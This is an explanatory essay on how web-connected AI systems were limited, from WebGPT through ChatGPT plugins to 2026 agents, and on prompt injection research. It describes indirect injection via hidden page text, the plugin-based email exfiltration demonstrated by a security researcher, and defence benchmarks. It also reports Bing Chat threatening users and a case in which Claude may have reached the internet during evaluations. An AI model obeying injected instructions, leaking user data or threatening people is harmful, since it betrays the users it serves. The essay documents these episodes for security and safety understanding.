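| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, WideSearch | 50.3% | 45.6% | Simulated summaries left out details |

### A calculator and a text editor

Anthropic trained a much broader skill offline. In October 2024 it released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving a cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that the company trained this skill on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and did not allow the model to access the internet during training "for safety reasons".

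Anthropic was surprised by how quickly the skill generalised to other software. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, Claude scored 14.9%, almost twice the 7.7% of the next-best model of the same kind. People generally score 70% to 75%. A model trained offline could therefore lead the field in 2024, but the field was still poor at the task. Anthropic described the model as slow and often error-prone. It did not report results for a version trained online, so it is unclear how much of the gap between Claude and people came from training offline.

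This was close to the plan raised in the 2022 debate to train offline and connect only the finished model. Anthropic also gave Hilton's reason for releasing the skill early, which was to deal with safety problems before the stakes became too high. Its example suggests a company can want early experience with connected models and still train them offline.

In later developer documentation, which covers using the model rather than training it, Anthropic recommends running the model in a separate virtual machine, withholding login details and limiting internet access to an approved list of sites. Such restrictions depend on the isolation working, and in July 2026 Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations after finding runs in which Claude may have reached the internet.

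### How much does staying offline cost?

A model that searches and reads seems to lose little by training without the live web. Writing queries, picking sources and combining facts all carry over from stored or simulated results to live search. In the one closely matched comparison, the loss was about two points, and simulators can make up for such a loss by controlling how hard the task is. Offline training also saves money and time, so a developer might choose it even if safety were not a concern.

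There is much less evidence that models can learn to operate websites offline. *WebFactory* (2026) reports that models trained on offline sites transfer effectively to live ones, but other researchers still train online. The *OpenWebRL* (2026) team trained a model with 4 billion weights on about 54,000 attempts collected on the live web, using around 300 hours of processor time. To test the model on live sites, the team used a commercial browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. Obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, redesigned pages and sudden errors are hard to reproduce offline, and a developer could simulate only the ones they anticipated.

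Some of these substitutes weren't available to OpenAI in 2021, because language models were probably too weak to simulate a search engine convincingly. But stored pages were available, as Facebook's chatbot research had shown. Most of WebGPT's training questions were requests for explanations that didn't require recent news. OpenAI could probably have trained it on a large stored collection with a modest loss in quality, though this would have meant doing without Bing's ranking and doing more engineering.

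Hilton's claim that strict limits have significant drawbacks therefore seems wrong for training a model like WebGPT. It is more plausible for the finished product, because a model without live access cannot look up this morning's news, however well it learned to search.

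## Which limits survived when browsing and plugins were sold in 2023?

In 2023, companies began selling assistants that could look up the day's news. In February, Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine. On 23 March, OpenAI announced plugins, tools that ChatGPT could call during a conversation. OpenAI kept WebGPT's read-only limit for one of them, a web browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms. It did not apply that limit to others, which came from outside companies and could act on a user's behalf.

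### From waitlist to product

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company's running log of changes. ChatGPT Plus is a paid subscription.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Microsoft introduces Bing Chat |
| 23 March | OpenAI announces plugins and starts admitting people from a waitlist |
| 12 May | Browsing and third-party plugins start reaching all Plus subscribers as a beta |
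| 22 June | Browsing reaches the mobile app |
| 3 July | OpenAI switches browsing off |
| 6 July | The code interpreter, which has no internet access, starts reaching all Plus subscribers |
| 27 September | Browsing starts to return |
| 17 October | Browsing leaves beta |

Browsing came to phones in June, which *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose* (Lazzaro, 2023) wrongly gives as the date of browsing's first release.

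OpenAI withdrew browsing because ChatGPT sometimes supplied the full text of a web page when a user asked for it. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* (2023) reports that users had noticed the week before that it could get behind some paywalls. OpenAI's notice did not explain how. One likely cause is that some news sites send the whole article to every visitor and use a script to cover it, and a text-based browser would not run that script. Backpack's "Are you sure?" prompt failed to stop Google's accelerator in 2005 because the accelerator did not run the prompt's script either.

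A ban on filling in forms could not have stopped a model from copying out publishers' articles, since the browser only fetched a page and passed on its contents. Publishers complained of losing readers this way, whereas the side effects that Nakano and colleagues discussed in 2021 were changes to the web, such as a forged Wikipedia edit.

WebGPT could open only search results and links it found on pages. The notice also suggests that this limit no longer applied to ChatGPT's browser, which could probably open an address that a user had typed into the conversation.

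### A safety reason for leaving out forms

According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the company's browser could send only GET requests, which "reduces (but does not eliminate) certain classes of safety risks". OpenAI excluded "transactional" operations, such as submitting a form, because these had "more surface area for security and safety issues".

The limit on forms was much the same as WebGPT's, but OpenAI now justified it by risk. In 2021 the researchers had explained their browser's design by its task, which didn't require forms. ChatGPT's users had plenty of uses for forms, and OpenAI itself mentioned booking flights and ordering food as things plugins might help with, so risk was the only remaining reason for the limit.

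OpenAI was right to add that the limit did not eliminate the risk, since a badly built link can change something when a browser follows it. It also described several measures that the WebGPT paper does not mention:

- The browser identified itself to every site as ChatGPT-User, and OpenAI published the network addresses it used. Site owners could therefore recognise its visits and leave them out of their visitor counts.
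- It obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists pages that automated visitors should leave alone. When a site refused a visit, the user might see the message "click failed".
- OpenAI limited how fast the browser sent requests, so that it would not overload a server.
- The browser ran in a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems.

The first three deal with side effects that a ban on forms does not prevent. The owners of a wiki like Instiki, for example, could have listed its "Revert" links in robots.txt, and ChatGPT would not have followed them. This helps only owners who know which of their links are dangerous, and those owners would usually do better to fix the links. Isolating the browser mostly protected OpenAI, because a page that attacked the browser would not immediately reach the company's other computers.

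Searches still went through Bing, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft's work to favour reliable sources and keep out harmful material. OpenAI named several systems as motivations for the browser, including WebGPT and Facebook's BlenderBot 2. Three of WebGPT's authors, Jacob Hilton, Christina Kim and John Schulman, are listed as contributors to the launch. The list covers every kind of plugin and doesn't show who worked on the browser or what any of them thought of the plugins that could take actions.

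### Programs without a connection

OpenAI also launched a code interpreter, which let the model write and run Python programs. These programs had no internet access, because OpenAI wanted to make sure that code written by the model would not have "unintended side-effects in the real world". OpenAI accepted that the restriction made the tool less useful and called the restriction "the right initial tradeoff".

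Programs warranted stricter limits than browsing because a program with an internet connection can send any kind of request to any address, thousands of times a minute. If the model could write such programs, it could submit a form with a few lines of code, bypassing the browser's restriction to GET requests.

The interpreter also let the model build on its earlier results only until the conversation ended or the session reached a time limit. Habryka had worried about models that store information online for later use. Because the interpreter had no internet connection, it could pass information to a later session only if the user downloaded a file and uploaded it again.

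A fourth kind of plugin, for retrieval, let ChatGPT search documents that a developer or company had chosen to share. OpenAI said these plugins had no external effects and that the main risk was showing private documents to people not authorized to see them.

| Tool at launch | Reaches the live web? | Can change something outside ChatGPT? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Yes | Only through badly built links | GET requests only |
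| Code interpreter | No | No, unless a user takes its output elsewhere | No internet access |
| Retrieval plugin | No, it searches a chosen set of documents | No | The developer selects the documents |
| Third-party plugins | Yes, through another company's service | Yes, if the service allows it | The operations that company offers |

### How a request becomes an email

Twelve companies built the first third-party plugins, including the travel site Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. To make one, a developer needed an API, an interface through which programs can use a service. The developer then wrote a short file called a manifest and a specification that listed the available operations.

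OpenAI published a sample manifest for a to-do list plugin. It has one name and description for people and another for the model ("An app for managing a user's TODOs"). It also includes the address of the specification and a setting showing that the service needs no login.

Zapier, a service that connects other applications, is a more consequential example. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* lists Gmail, Google Sheets and Trello among the programs it could reach. Suppose a user wants to email a friend about crows through a plugin like this. The details below are invented, but they follow the route OpenAI described.

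1. The user connects an email account and switches the plugin on at the start of a conversation.
2. ChatGPT's software adds the plugin's documentation to the text that the model reads.
3. The user asks for the email. The model finds an operation for sending mail in the documentation and writes a call to it, with the friend's address, a subject line and a message.
4. OpenAI's system passes the call to the plugin company's server, which sends the email from the user's account.
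5. The server returns a confirmation, and the model tells the user that the message has gone.

None of this passes through the browser, so the restriction to GET requests does not apply. The plugin also acts through the user's account, which WebGPT could not do.

Many plugin requests were harmless. In The Decoder's example, a user asks where to spend a few nights in Paris, and the model answers using data from a hotel-booking plugin. A plugin can leave the booking itself to the user. The announcement does not specify which of the first twelve plugins would complete a purchase.

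OpenAI called third-party plugins a "safety-first" way to connect its models to the outside world. This was partly justified, because the model could call only the operations that a company had listed, and the company knew that a language model would be using them, unlike the owners of the sites that Google's accelerator damaged in 2005. But how much this restricted the model depended on which operations the company listed.

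davidad (2023), the online name of the AI researcher David Dalrymple, pointed out the tension a day after the launch. OpenAI had disconnected its code tool for the sake of safety, he wrote, and had also partnered with Zapier so that ChatGPT could execute over 50,000 actions in 5,000 apps.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile than he implied, because a company can check a list of actions but not every program that a model might write. At a minute each, one person could check 50,000 actions in about 21 working weeks. But harm can also come from combinations of actions, such as opening a private document and then emailing it to a stranger. There are 2.5 billion ways to follow one action with another, too many for anyone to review one by one.

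### Did plugins cross Hilton's line?

Hilton wanted developers to think carefully before they trained a model on tasks like sending an email. His limit applied to training, and OpenAI was offering users a finished model, so the launch did not violate it.

How close OpenAI came depends on how it taught the model to use plugins. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz first assumed that OpenAI had only given the model written instructions. A reader of *GPT-4 Plugs In*, his post about the launch, objected that OpenAI must have adjusted the model's weights. The reader cited an article by Stephen Wolfram, whose company made one of the plugins. Wolfram wrote that ChatGPT had been "taught when to reach out" to the plugin, and Mowshowitz corrected his post. OpenAI's log also describes "an experimental model that knows when and how to use external plugins".

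Wolfram's plugin does calculations, so a model can practise using it without affecting anyone. Training a model to call plugins that send messages or buy things would have been much closer to what Hilton had in mind, unless the calls went to dummy services. OpenAI did not describe its training method in the announcement.

Training and use were also becoming harder to separate. In May 2023 OpenAI let users turn off their chat history and promised not to train its models on conversations held with history off, which implies that it might train on others. If those included plugin calls, a later model could learn from what an earlier one had done on live services. Actions would affect later behavior more slowly this way than in the process Nakano and colleagues described, since people would first have to select the conversations and start a new round of training.

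### What OpenAI's testers found

Before the launch, testers inside and outside the company played the part of attackers, a practice called red-teaming. They found that plugins released without safeguards could perform "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse information that ChatGPT sent them. In a prompt injection, the model obeys instructions in text that it reads as data.

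A ban on forms would stop the emails but do little about the other risks, because a model that only reads can still come across injected instructions and reveal information in its requests. Plugins also gave outsiders a new way to reach the model. The model read each plugin's description, so a dishonest developer could write directly to the model without waiting for it to visit a web page.

These findings are hard to assess because OpenAI published no success rates and didn't explain which safeguard dealt with which attack. It said it was using the results to restrict risky behaviour by plugins and to make plugin activity more visible to users. The findings also contributed to its decision to release plugins gradually.

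All four examples involve people misusing the system. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that a model might take "mistaken or misaligned actions", which is closer to the worry about WebGPT, but it reported no test of this. Mowshowitz (2023) took the list to mean that the testers had found plenty of problems "while checking for the wrong kind of problem". He also reported that users had found more than 80 unreleased plugins by removing one parameter from a request, and that they could use them because the only checks ran on the user's own computer.

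### Reckless, or nothing new?

A month after the launch, the physicist Max Tegmark listed what he called past wisdom about what not to do with powerful AI in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). The list included teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet, giving it a public API and starting an arms race. He accused the industry of breaking all of these rules.

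Tegmark justified the rule about the internet by saying that an AI should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power. Habryka had made nearly the same argument about WebGPT. Tegmark's version had the same weakness, since GPT-4 had already learned from a great deal of web text. His reason also applies better to training than to browsing, because browsing on a user's behalf doesn't by itself change a model's weights.

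Mowshowitz harshly criticized the launch and thought that Zapier gave the model access to a user's whole private life. But he also made the best argument that little had changed. OpenAI already sold access to its models through an API, which any programmer could use to connect a model to an email account or a shop. A reader asked davidad what plugins made possible that the API had not.

Mowshowitz answered his own objection with four ways plugins could still add risk. They made it easier for people who can't program to connect a model to their accounts, and they gave developers a bigger audience for such connections. They could get everyone into bad habits. OpenAI could also train the model to use plugins well, which outsiders couldn't do. He still thought the underlying capabilities had changed little, but that the practical effect on users would be huge.

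His argument resembles the claim that WebGPT did little harm because Facebook had already connected a chatbot to a search engine. In both cases, the earlier step makes the later one look smaller, but it doesn't show that either was safe.

Computer security researchers had a different fear. In MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich said he expected assistants that browse to be "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was surprised that companies were dealing with each weakness as it came up, and wanted much more research in advance. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's work on AI security, conceded there was "no silver bullet". OpenAI declined to comment on what it was doing about the problem.

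The most important new argument of 2023 came from security researchers, who worried that strangers could take control of a model through the text it reads. This danger doesn't require the model to have aims of its own or to be clever enough to plan an escape. Nakano and colleagues had instead imagined a model that exploits the web to get a better score, and they were reassured by WebGPT's limited abilities.

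Others welcomed the launch, including Simon Willison, who had taken part in the 2005 argument over delete links. He thought plugins made ChatGPT much more interesting as a general-purpose tool, and wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (Willison, 2023) that they could launch or destroy a thousand start-ups. Within two weeks he also told MIT Technology Review that prompt injection had no good fixes, so his enthusiasm didn't depend on thinking the tools were secure.

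Someone who replied to davidad accepted that connecting a model to real-world controls could be dangerous, but only in the way that a self-driving car is. They argued that this type of model has no goals, so it will never take over the world. Another reader answered that a model without goals can still play a character that has them, citing a conversation in which Bing Chat had looked through a user's tweets about it and threatened to expose his personal information. Bing Chat's tools let it search but not publish, so it could not carry out the threat. A model that produced the same kind of text might have been able to act on it if it had a plugin for sending messages.

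Several people on LessWrong again discussed whether small failures are useful. One reader thought it better for these models to break "now while stakes are low", which had been Hilton's and Christiano's view. Another feared that if the visible failures were leaks, spam and petty vandalism, people might get used to them, as they had to earlier annoyances, and wrongly conclude that AI caused nothing worse. Either effect could prevail, depending on whether people see the early failures as the start of something more serious.

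A third reader blamed AI safety researchers for the lack of resistance. The reader argued that researchers had spent years explaining why a box would never hold a superintelligent AI, and companies had concluded that boxes weren't worth the trouble. The reader found it strange to complain afterwards when "no one ever said 'this needs to happen.'" Habryka had said something close to it in 2022, but only in a few comments in an online discussion, not in the strong public campaign the reader was imagining.

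*ChatGPT plugins the beginning of the end*, a short post on the same forum, also warned that once businesses had built language models into everything, any interruption would be economically unacceptable and there would be "no way back". OpenAI withdrew browsing that July and restored it twelve weeks later, when it was ready. This was only a small test of the warning, because browsing was then a beta for subscribers and few businesses can have depended on it.

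### What a gradual release could reveal

OpenAI defended the launch by saying it was going slowly. It started with a small group of users so that it could study how people used plugins and what went wrong, and it planned to widen access as it learned more. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called plugins "very experimental still". Hilton had defended WebGPT with the same argument for gaining experience early, and OpenAI now applied it to paying customers.

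When OpenAI switched browsing off, it presented the episode as proof that releasing the feature as a beta had worked. "This is why we started with a beta", it wrote, in a message reported in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* (2023). The claim is partly fair, because users found a problem and OpenAI acted on it, but browsing had by then been available to all Plus subscribers for seven weeks.

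Users can easily notice a paywalled article on the screen, however, and people enjoy posting about it. They are much less likely to notice that a plugin has kept their private information. Gradual release is also a weak answer to prompt injection, because OpenAI's testers had already found the problem before the launch. Starting small limited how many people were exposed to it, but nobody had a fix, and adding users would not produce one.

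The plugins that could act may have had too few users for anyone to learn much from them. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Willison relayed a June 2023 report that Altman thought plugins had not yet found a real market. The report, which came from a blog post its publisher had since taken down, matched Willison's experience. He used browsing and the code interpreter every day, but had not made a habit of using any third-party plugin.

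For him, at least, the useful tools were the ones with the tightest limits, which suggests that OpenAI gave up little that year by keeping browsing read-only. It also means that the lack of a known disaster in 2023 is poor evidence that the other plugins were safe.

### From missing commands to permission

When Mowshowitz read that the browser could send only GET requests, he wondered "how long that restriction will last". It lasted about two years, until OpenAI released Operator and then ChatGPT agent in 2025, which could fill in forms on ordinary websites. Instead of the read-only limit, OpenAI relied on asking users to confirm important actions and on monitoring what the agents did.

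WebGPT had no command for submitting forms, which protected websites however badly the model judged a situation. An agent that can submit any form, by contrast, is safe only if something recognises which submissions matter, stops in time, and asks a person who is paying attention. If a system recognised, say, 99% of consequential actions, an agent that took 20 of them in a month would have an 18% chance of completing at least one without asking.

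By August 2026, the protection that had mattered most for WebGPT, the lack of a login, was also gone. On 25 August, OpenAI announced that the browser in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, could act on some websites where the user has an account. The user enters the password, which the model never sees, and the browser may stay logged in for later tasks. OpenAI's examples include booking an appointment at a vehicle licensing office and filling out passport renewal forms. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will always ask before taking a consequential action, such as making a payment or reservation.

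| Limit | WebGPT, 2021 | ChatGPT's browser, March 2023 | ChatGPT Work's browser, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it submit forms? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it act in a user's account? | No | No | Yes, on some sites |
| What prevents a harmful purchase or post? | It has no command for it | It can send only GET requests | The user's confirmation, and control over which sites it may visit |

Confirmations work only if people read them, as OpenAI had recognised when it designed its check on web addresses. In September 2026, its default setting for plugins was "Allow low-risk actions", which means ChatGPT asks permission only for sensitive actions. On 14 September, the company extended this default to new connections with users' health information. It explained that more than 70% of the health feature's users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. ChatGPT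 would still need permission to email a running partner a training plan based on that data.

Asking users less often may make them take each question more seriously. It also makes the system's judgement of what is low-risk more important, and users can inspect that judgement less easily than a rule about GET requests.

Users are also less likely to be watching. OpenAI advertises ChatGPT Work's browser as a way to hand over a task and step away. In late September it introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computers, and it asks users to define in advance what a dot may do alone. Monitoring has to catch some of what an absent user would have noticed. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI added a monitor that checks for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions and can pause or stop the conversation until the user has reviewed it.

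Some tools still have read-only access. In September 2026 OpenAI gave American clinicians who use ChatGPT nine read-only apps for searching public sources on subjects such as clinical trials and medication. The apps have no access to patients' charts, but OpenAI still tells clinicians to leave protected health information out of their searches, since a query can disclose it.

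## What can a web page do to the model that reads it?

A read-only tool limits what a model can do to websites, but the text it reads can still influence its behavior. Nakano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that live web access could pose risks "both to the user and to others". The risks they described all came from the model's own actions, such as editing Wikipedia. Neither that discussion nor the paper's ten appendices mentions a page written to steer the model.

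A formatting rule in WebGPT is the closest the early papers come to addressing what a page can do to the model. WebGPT's software marked links with a pair of rare bracket characters. If a page's own text contained those characters, the software replaced them with similar ones and left ordinary words unchanged, so a page could not fake a link just by including the brackets. The appendix gives no security reason for this, and the team may only have wanted to avoid confusing the model.

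### One stream of text

WebGPT received its task and the visible part of the page as a single block of text. In the crow example, the page text includes a blog commenter's name and the date of the comment, so material from a stranger appeared a few lines above the prompt for the model's next action.

A language model predicts the next token from all the text in front of it. Training can teach it to give the user's question more weight than the page, but nothing in the text reliably marks which words are instructions. If a page contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may obey it, which is called prompt injection. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that read mail and edit files. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved documents all reach the agent as text, and it has "no structural mechanism"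 for separating them.

According to an Ars Technica report archived in the AI Incident Database, researchers discovered prompt injection in September 2022, nine months after OpenAI announced WebGPT. In applications built on GPT-3, a user could type text telling the model to ignore the developer's instruction, and the model often did. Heavybit interviewed Simon Willison as the person who coined the term. The technology writer Donald Papp, quoted in HOLO's *Hacker Tricks GPT-3 into Claiming Responsibility for 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster* (2022), compared the attack to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate channel for data.

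In these early cases the attacker was the user, who mostly embarrassed the company that ran the application. Search engines let a third party attack. The academic Mark Riedl added a line to his profile page, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Human visitors could not see the line, but software that extracts a page's text ignores its colours. Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023) quotes Willison's report that Bing then described Riedl that way when asked about him. Willison expected shops to use similar hidden text to ask for their products to be favoured in comparisons.

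### What researchers got Bing Chat to do

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection and made the first systematic study of it. They tested Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and mock applications they built on OpenAI's models. The mock applications could search, fetch pages, read and send email, and keep notes, but these functions all returned material the researchers had prepared, and nothing reached a real system.

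| Class of harm | What the researchers demonstrated | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The model coaxed a name out of the user and put it into a link | Bing Chat and a mock application |
| Fraud | The model promised a gift card to make the user log in on a false page | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The model recommended harmful links | Bing Chat |
| Malware | An email made the model forward the same attack to the user's contacts | Mock application |
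| Intrusion | The model fetched new orders from an attacker's server, or picked up an old attack from its own notes | Mock application |
| Intrusion | Comments in a software package altered code suggestions | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | The model gave false summaries, refused to use a newspaper, and denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Availability | The model ran out of time on pointless background work, or garbled its own searches | Bing Chat |

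In the first of these tests, the injected text instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's name without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. One of the researchers played a user who asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether the user wrote under a real name. It later offered a link to a "secret online community", with a personal code made from the letters of the name. An attacker needs little skill if the model can work out the details. The researchers reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left in the spelling mistakes to show how little skill was needed.

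Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known trick for getting around its rules, but the same trick worked when it came from a web page. Microsoft had apparently filtered users' messages but not the pages the model read.

The researchers tested the real Bing Chat, but in an artificial setting. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat the page that a user had open, so they opened files on their own computers with attacks hidden in them. They did not publish the attacks where Bing's search could find them, because other users might have come across them. The study shows that Bing Chat followed hostile text once it had read it, but Riedl's joke is better evidence that such text could reach it through an ordinary search. The most alarming results, the self-forwarding email and the remote control, come only from mock applications. The attack on GitHub Copilot was much less effective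 inside larger programs. The researchers did not measure success rates, which they considered hard to do because conversations develop differently each time.

Greshake published a version on the project's web page in which the hidden text had a font size of zero. The user only had to have the page open while talking to Bing Chat, even about something else. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison called letting chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

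### From a web page to a mailbox

Greshake and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's plugins, but Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace the Red, did. He noticed that text on a page he had opened made ChatGPT use the Expedia plugin to start a flight search he had not asked for. A flight search is harmless, so he looked for a more powerful plugin and found Zapier, which could read a user's email.

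Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how Rehberger asked ChatGPT to read a web page through a plugin called WebPilot. The page contained instructions, and ChatGPT followed them by fetching his latest email through Zapier, summarising it, and opening a web address that contained the summary. The owner of that address could then read the summary. In May 2023, Willison wrote in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* that this was the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that he had seen, though it was a demonstration with no real victim. Anyone who can add text to a page, for instance by leaving a comment, can attempt the same attack without owning the page.

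Security engineers call a program in ChatGPT's position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority from one person, and somebody else tricks it into using that authority. The malicious pages that worried Willison in 2005 exploited a logged-in user's browser in the same way. The older attack mainly threatens actions that change something. In Rehberger's version, Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out, an attacker could also exploit operations that only read, because ChatGPT could pass on what it had found.

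Zapier responded quickly by making users confirm such actions on its own website. The confirmation had to happen outside the chat, because a page that controlled ChatGPT could also have made it click "yes". Saif, a plugin developer, asked for advice on OpenAI's forum in *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*. Saif thought that having to approve every request made a product worse to use, and hoped for a compromise.

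Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* found that 51 of 445 approved plugins used a system that lets a plugin act through the user's account on another service. Rehberger tried a few of these and found more, besides Zapier, that he could exploit. A malicious page could use one of them, Chat with Code, to create software repositories in the user's GitHub account. OpenAI removed that plugin from its store.

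### Why reading is enough for a leak

In the email demonstration, ChatGPT only fetched a page, a message, and then another page. A rule that let it read anything but never post, buy or edit would have allowed all three steps.

A leak of this kind requires private data that the model can see, text from an attacker, and a way to send requests out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to The world this wiki's *Simon Willison*, a machine-written digest of articles from the Economist. The request can be an ordinary page visit, since the address can contain the data. Without all three elements, the model cannot leak the data by itself, but it may still persuade the user to leak it.

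| System | Private data | Text from strangers | Outgoing requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 2021 | Only what the question contained | Yes | Searches and existing links |
| ChatGPT's code interpreter, 2023 | Files the user uploads | Possibly, in those files | None |
| ChatGPT with WebPilot and Zapier, 2023 | The user's mailbox | Yes | Any web address |

WebGPT had the second element and a weak form of the third, but it had access to almost no data worth stealing. Connecting the same browser to someone's inbox would have removed that protection, even without adding a command for submitting forms.

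Some injections can cause harm without using private data or making an outgoing request. Hidden text can make a model give a false summary or recommend a particular pair of headphones, which harms the user as soon as they believe the answer. Limiting the model's requests cannot prevent this, because the answer goes to the user and not to a website.

### Bing Chat reads about itself

Text on the web can also change a model's behaviour when nobody intends it to. In early February 2023, a Stanford student used prompt injection to make Bing Chat reveal its hidden instructions. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports that Marvin von Hagen, a student from Germany, also obtained a list of the chatbot's rules and posted them on Twitter. A few days later he asked Bing Chat what it knew about him. A transcript published by Boing Boing (2023) shows that it searched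 for "Marvin von Hagen" and "Bing Chat" before answering. It found his posts, called him a potential threat and wrote that its rules were "more important than not harming you".

Bing Chat could then find the news coverage. When users asked it about an Ars Technica article on the leaked instructions, it gave hostile replies, which Ars Technica described in a follow-up quoted in beSpacific's *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*. When a Tom's Hardware reporter asked about the article, Bing Chat answered that it was a hoax by someone who wanted to harm Bing Chat or its service. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* reported that Bing Chat then reacted to the follow-up by calling the journalist who wrote it "the culprit and the enemy".

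Many of these conversations exist only as screenshots. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a collection of examples, concedes that some could be fake but argues that the examples share quirks that would be hard for a person to imitate. The Tom's Hardware test makes it more likely that the general pattern was real.

Bing Chat started each conversation without a record of earlier ones, but what it said in one conversation could affect what it said in another. A user published its output, a journalist wrote about it, Bing's search indexed the article, and Bing Chat retrieved the text in a later conversation. The web worked as a memory, although the model could not publish anything and other people decided what went into it. This did not require the model to have a goal of being remembered.

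In 2022, Oliver Habryka worried that a model with internet access would store information for itself where its developers could not reach it. The Bing cases show that a read-only model can acquire a similar memory without storing anything itself. Developers who want each conversation to start afresh therefore have to consider search results as well as storage. An attacker could also exploit this memory by publishing false accounts of a chatbot for it to find. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a more direct form of this attack in a mock application that kept notes. Once the attack was in the notes, the researchers reset the model, which behaved normally until a user asked it to recall the last conversation.

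### How well do the defences work?

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the model's instructions, telling it to ignore commands in web pages. The model reads the warning and the page in the same stream of text, so a persuasive page may counteract the warning. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested such warnings on two browser agents built on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers combined ten websites, six kinds of pop-up and three attacks into 180 pages and ran each agent on every page three times. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 89% of runs with one agent and 92% with the other. One published warning left these rates unchanged, and with another they were 94% and 97%.

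Training the model to resist works much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition, developed with leading AI companies and government institutes, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They made more than 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. An attack counted only if it made the model do something harmful and hide it from the user, which is harder than just diverting the model. But the contestants could see the whole conversation, which someone who writes a web page normally cannot.

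Resistance depended more on the model's family and training than on how capable it was. No model was immune, and a low success rate per attempt offers less protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 8 attempts at a success rate of 8.5%, or after 139 attempts at 0.5%. A program can generate 139 variations of a paragraph in minutes. The contestants also found strategies that worked on several model families, and attacks that had beaten the most resistant models succeeded against others 44% to 81% of the time.

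A developer can instead use a filter to catch hostile text before the model reads it. *MUZZLE* (2026) tested well-known filters, including several from Meta and ProtectAI, against injections that an automated attacker had found by trial and error. The filters had scored nearly perfectly in their own evaluations, but they did poorly on complete browser pages containing the new attacks. Even when the researchers gave them the hostile text by itself, the better ones caught at most about 60%. A fixed test set doesn't measure the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the filter before writing the attack.

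Greshake and colleagues had predicted that if a filter is a language model capable enough to understand a disguised instruction, it might be taken over by that instruction too. A simpler filter is less vulnerable to this, but it can miss text that the main model can decode. Greshake's team had already got Bing Chat to decode a hidden attack and carry it out.

Search companies can also act earlier by keeping hostile pages out of the results. Microsoft warns in its rules for website owners, quoted by Search Engine Land, that Bing may demote or remove sites that attempt prompt injection. The penalty is a stronger deterrent for shops that depend on search traffic than for thieves.

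A third approach accepts that the model will sometimes obey a hostile page and limits what it can do when that happens. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed, one model has access to tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the text but has no tools. The first model handles the second's output without seeing its contents, for example by sending "summary 1" to the user's screen. A hostile page can still corrupt the summary, but it cannot make the first model open a mailbox. This limits the assistant's flexibility, because it often has to read a page to decide what to do next. OpenAI's 2026 check on web addresses applies the same approach at the point where data would leave.

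The last defence is to ask the user. Rehberger recommended that ChatGPT show which plugin it was about to call and exactly what data it would send. This message would have exposed his own attack if the user had read it. He also recommended that one plugin should not be able to trigger another by default.

Attack rates from different studies are hard to compare, and some are wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* rescored the same recorded runs and found a success rate of 21.7% when the scorer counted any use of the tool the attacker had in mind, but 1.2% when it also checked that the agent had used the tool as the attacker wanted. One model with a reported rate of 62.8% had obeyed none of the attacks, although it had read the hostile text in 41 of 43 cases. Errors can also make a system look safer than it is. A separate fault removed 91% of the attacks before the agent saw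 them, but still counted each one as a trial.

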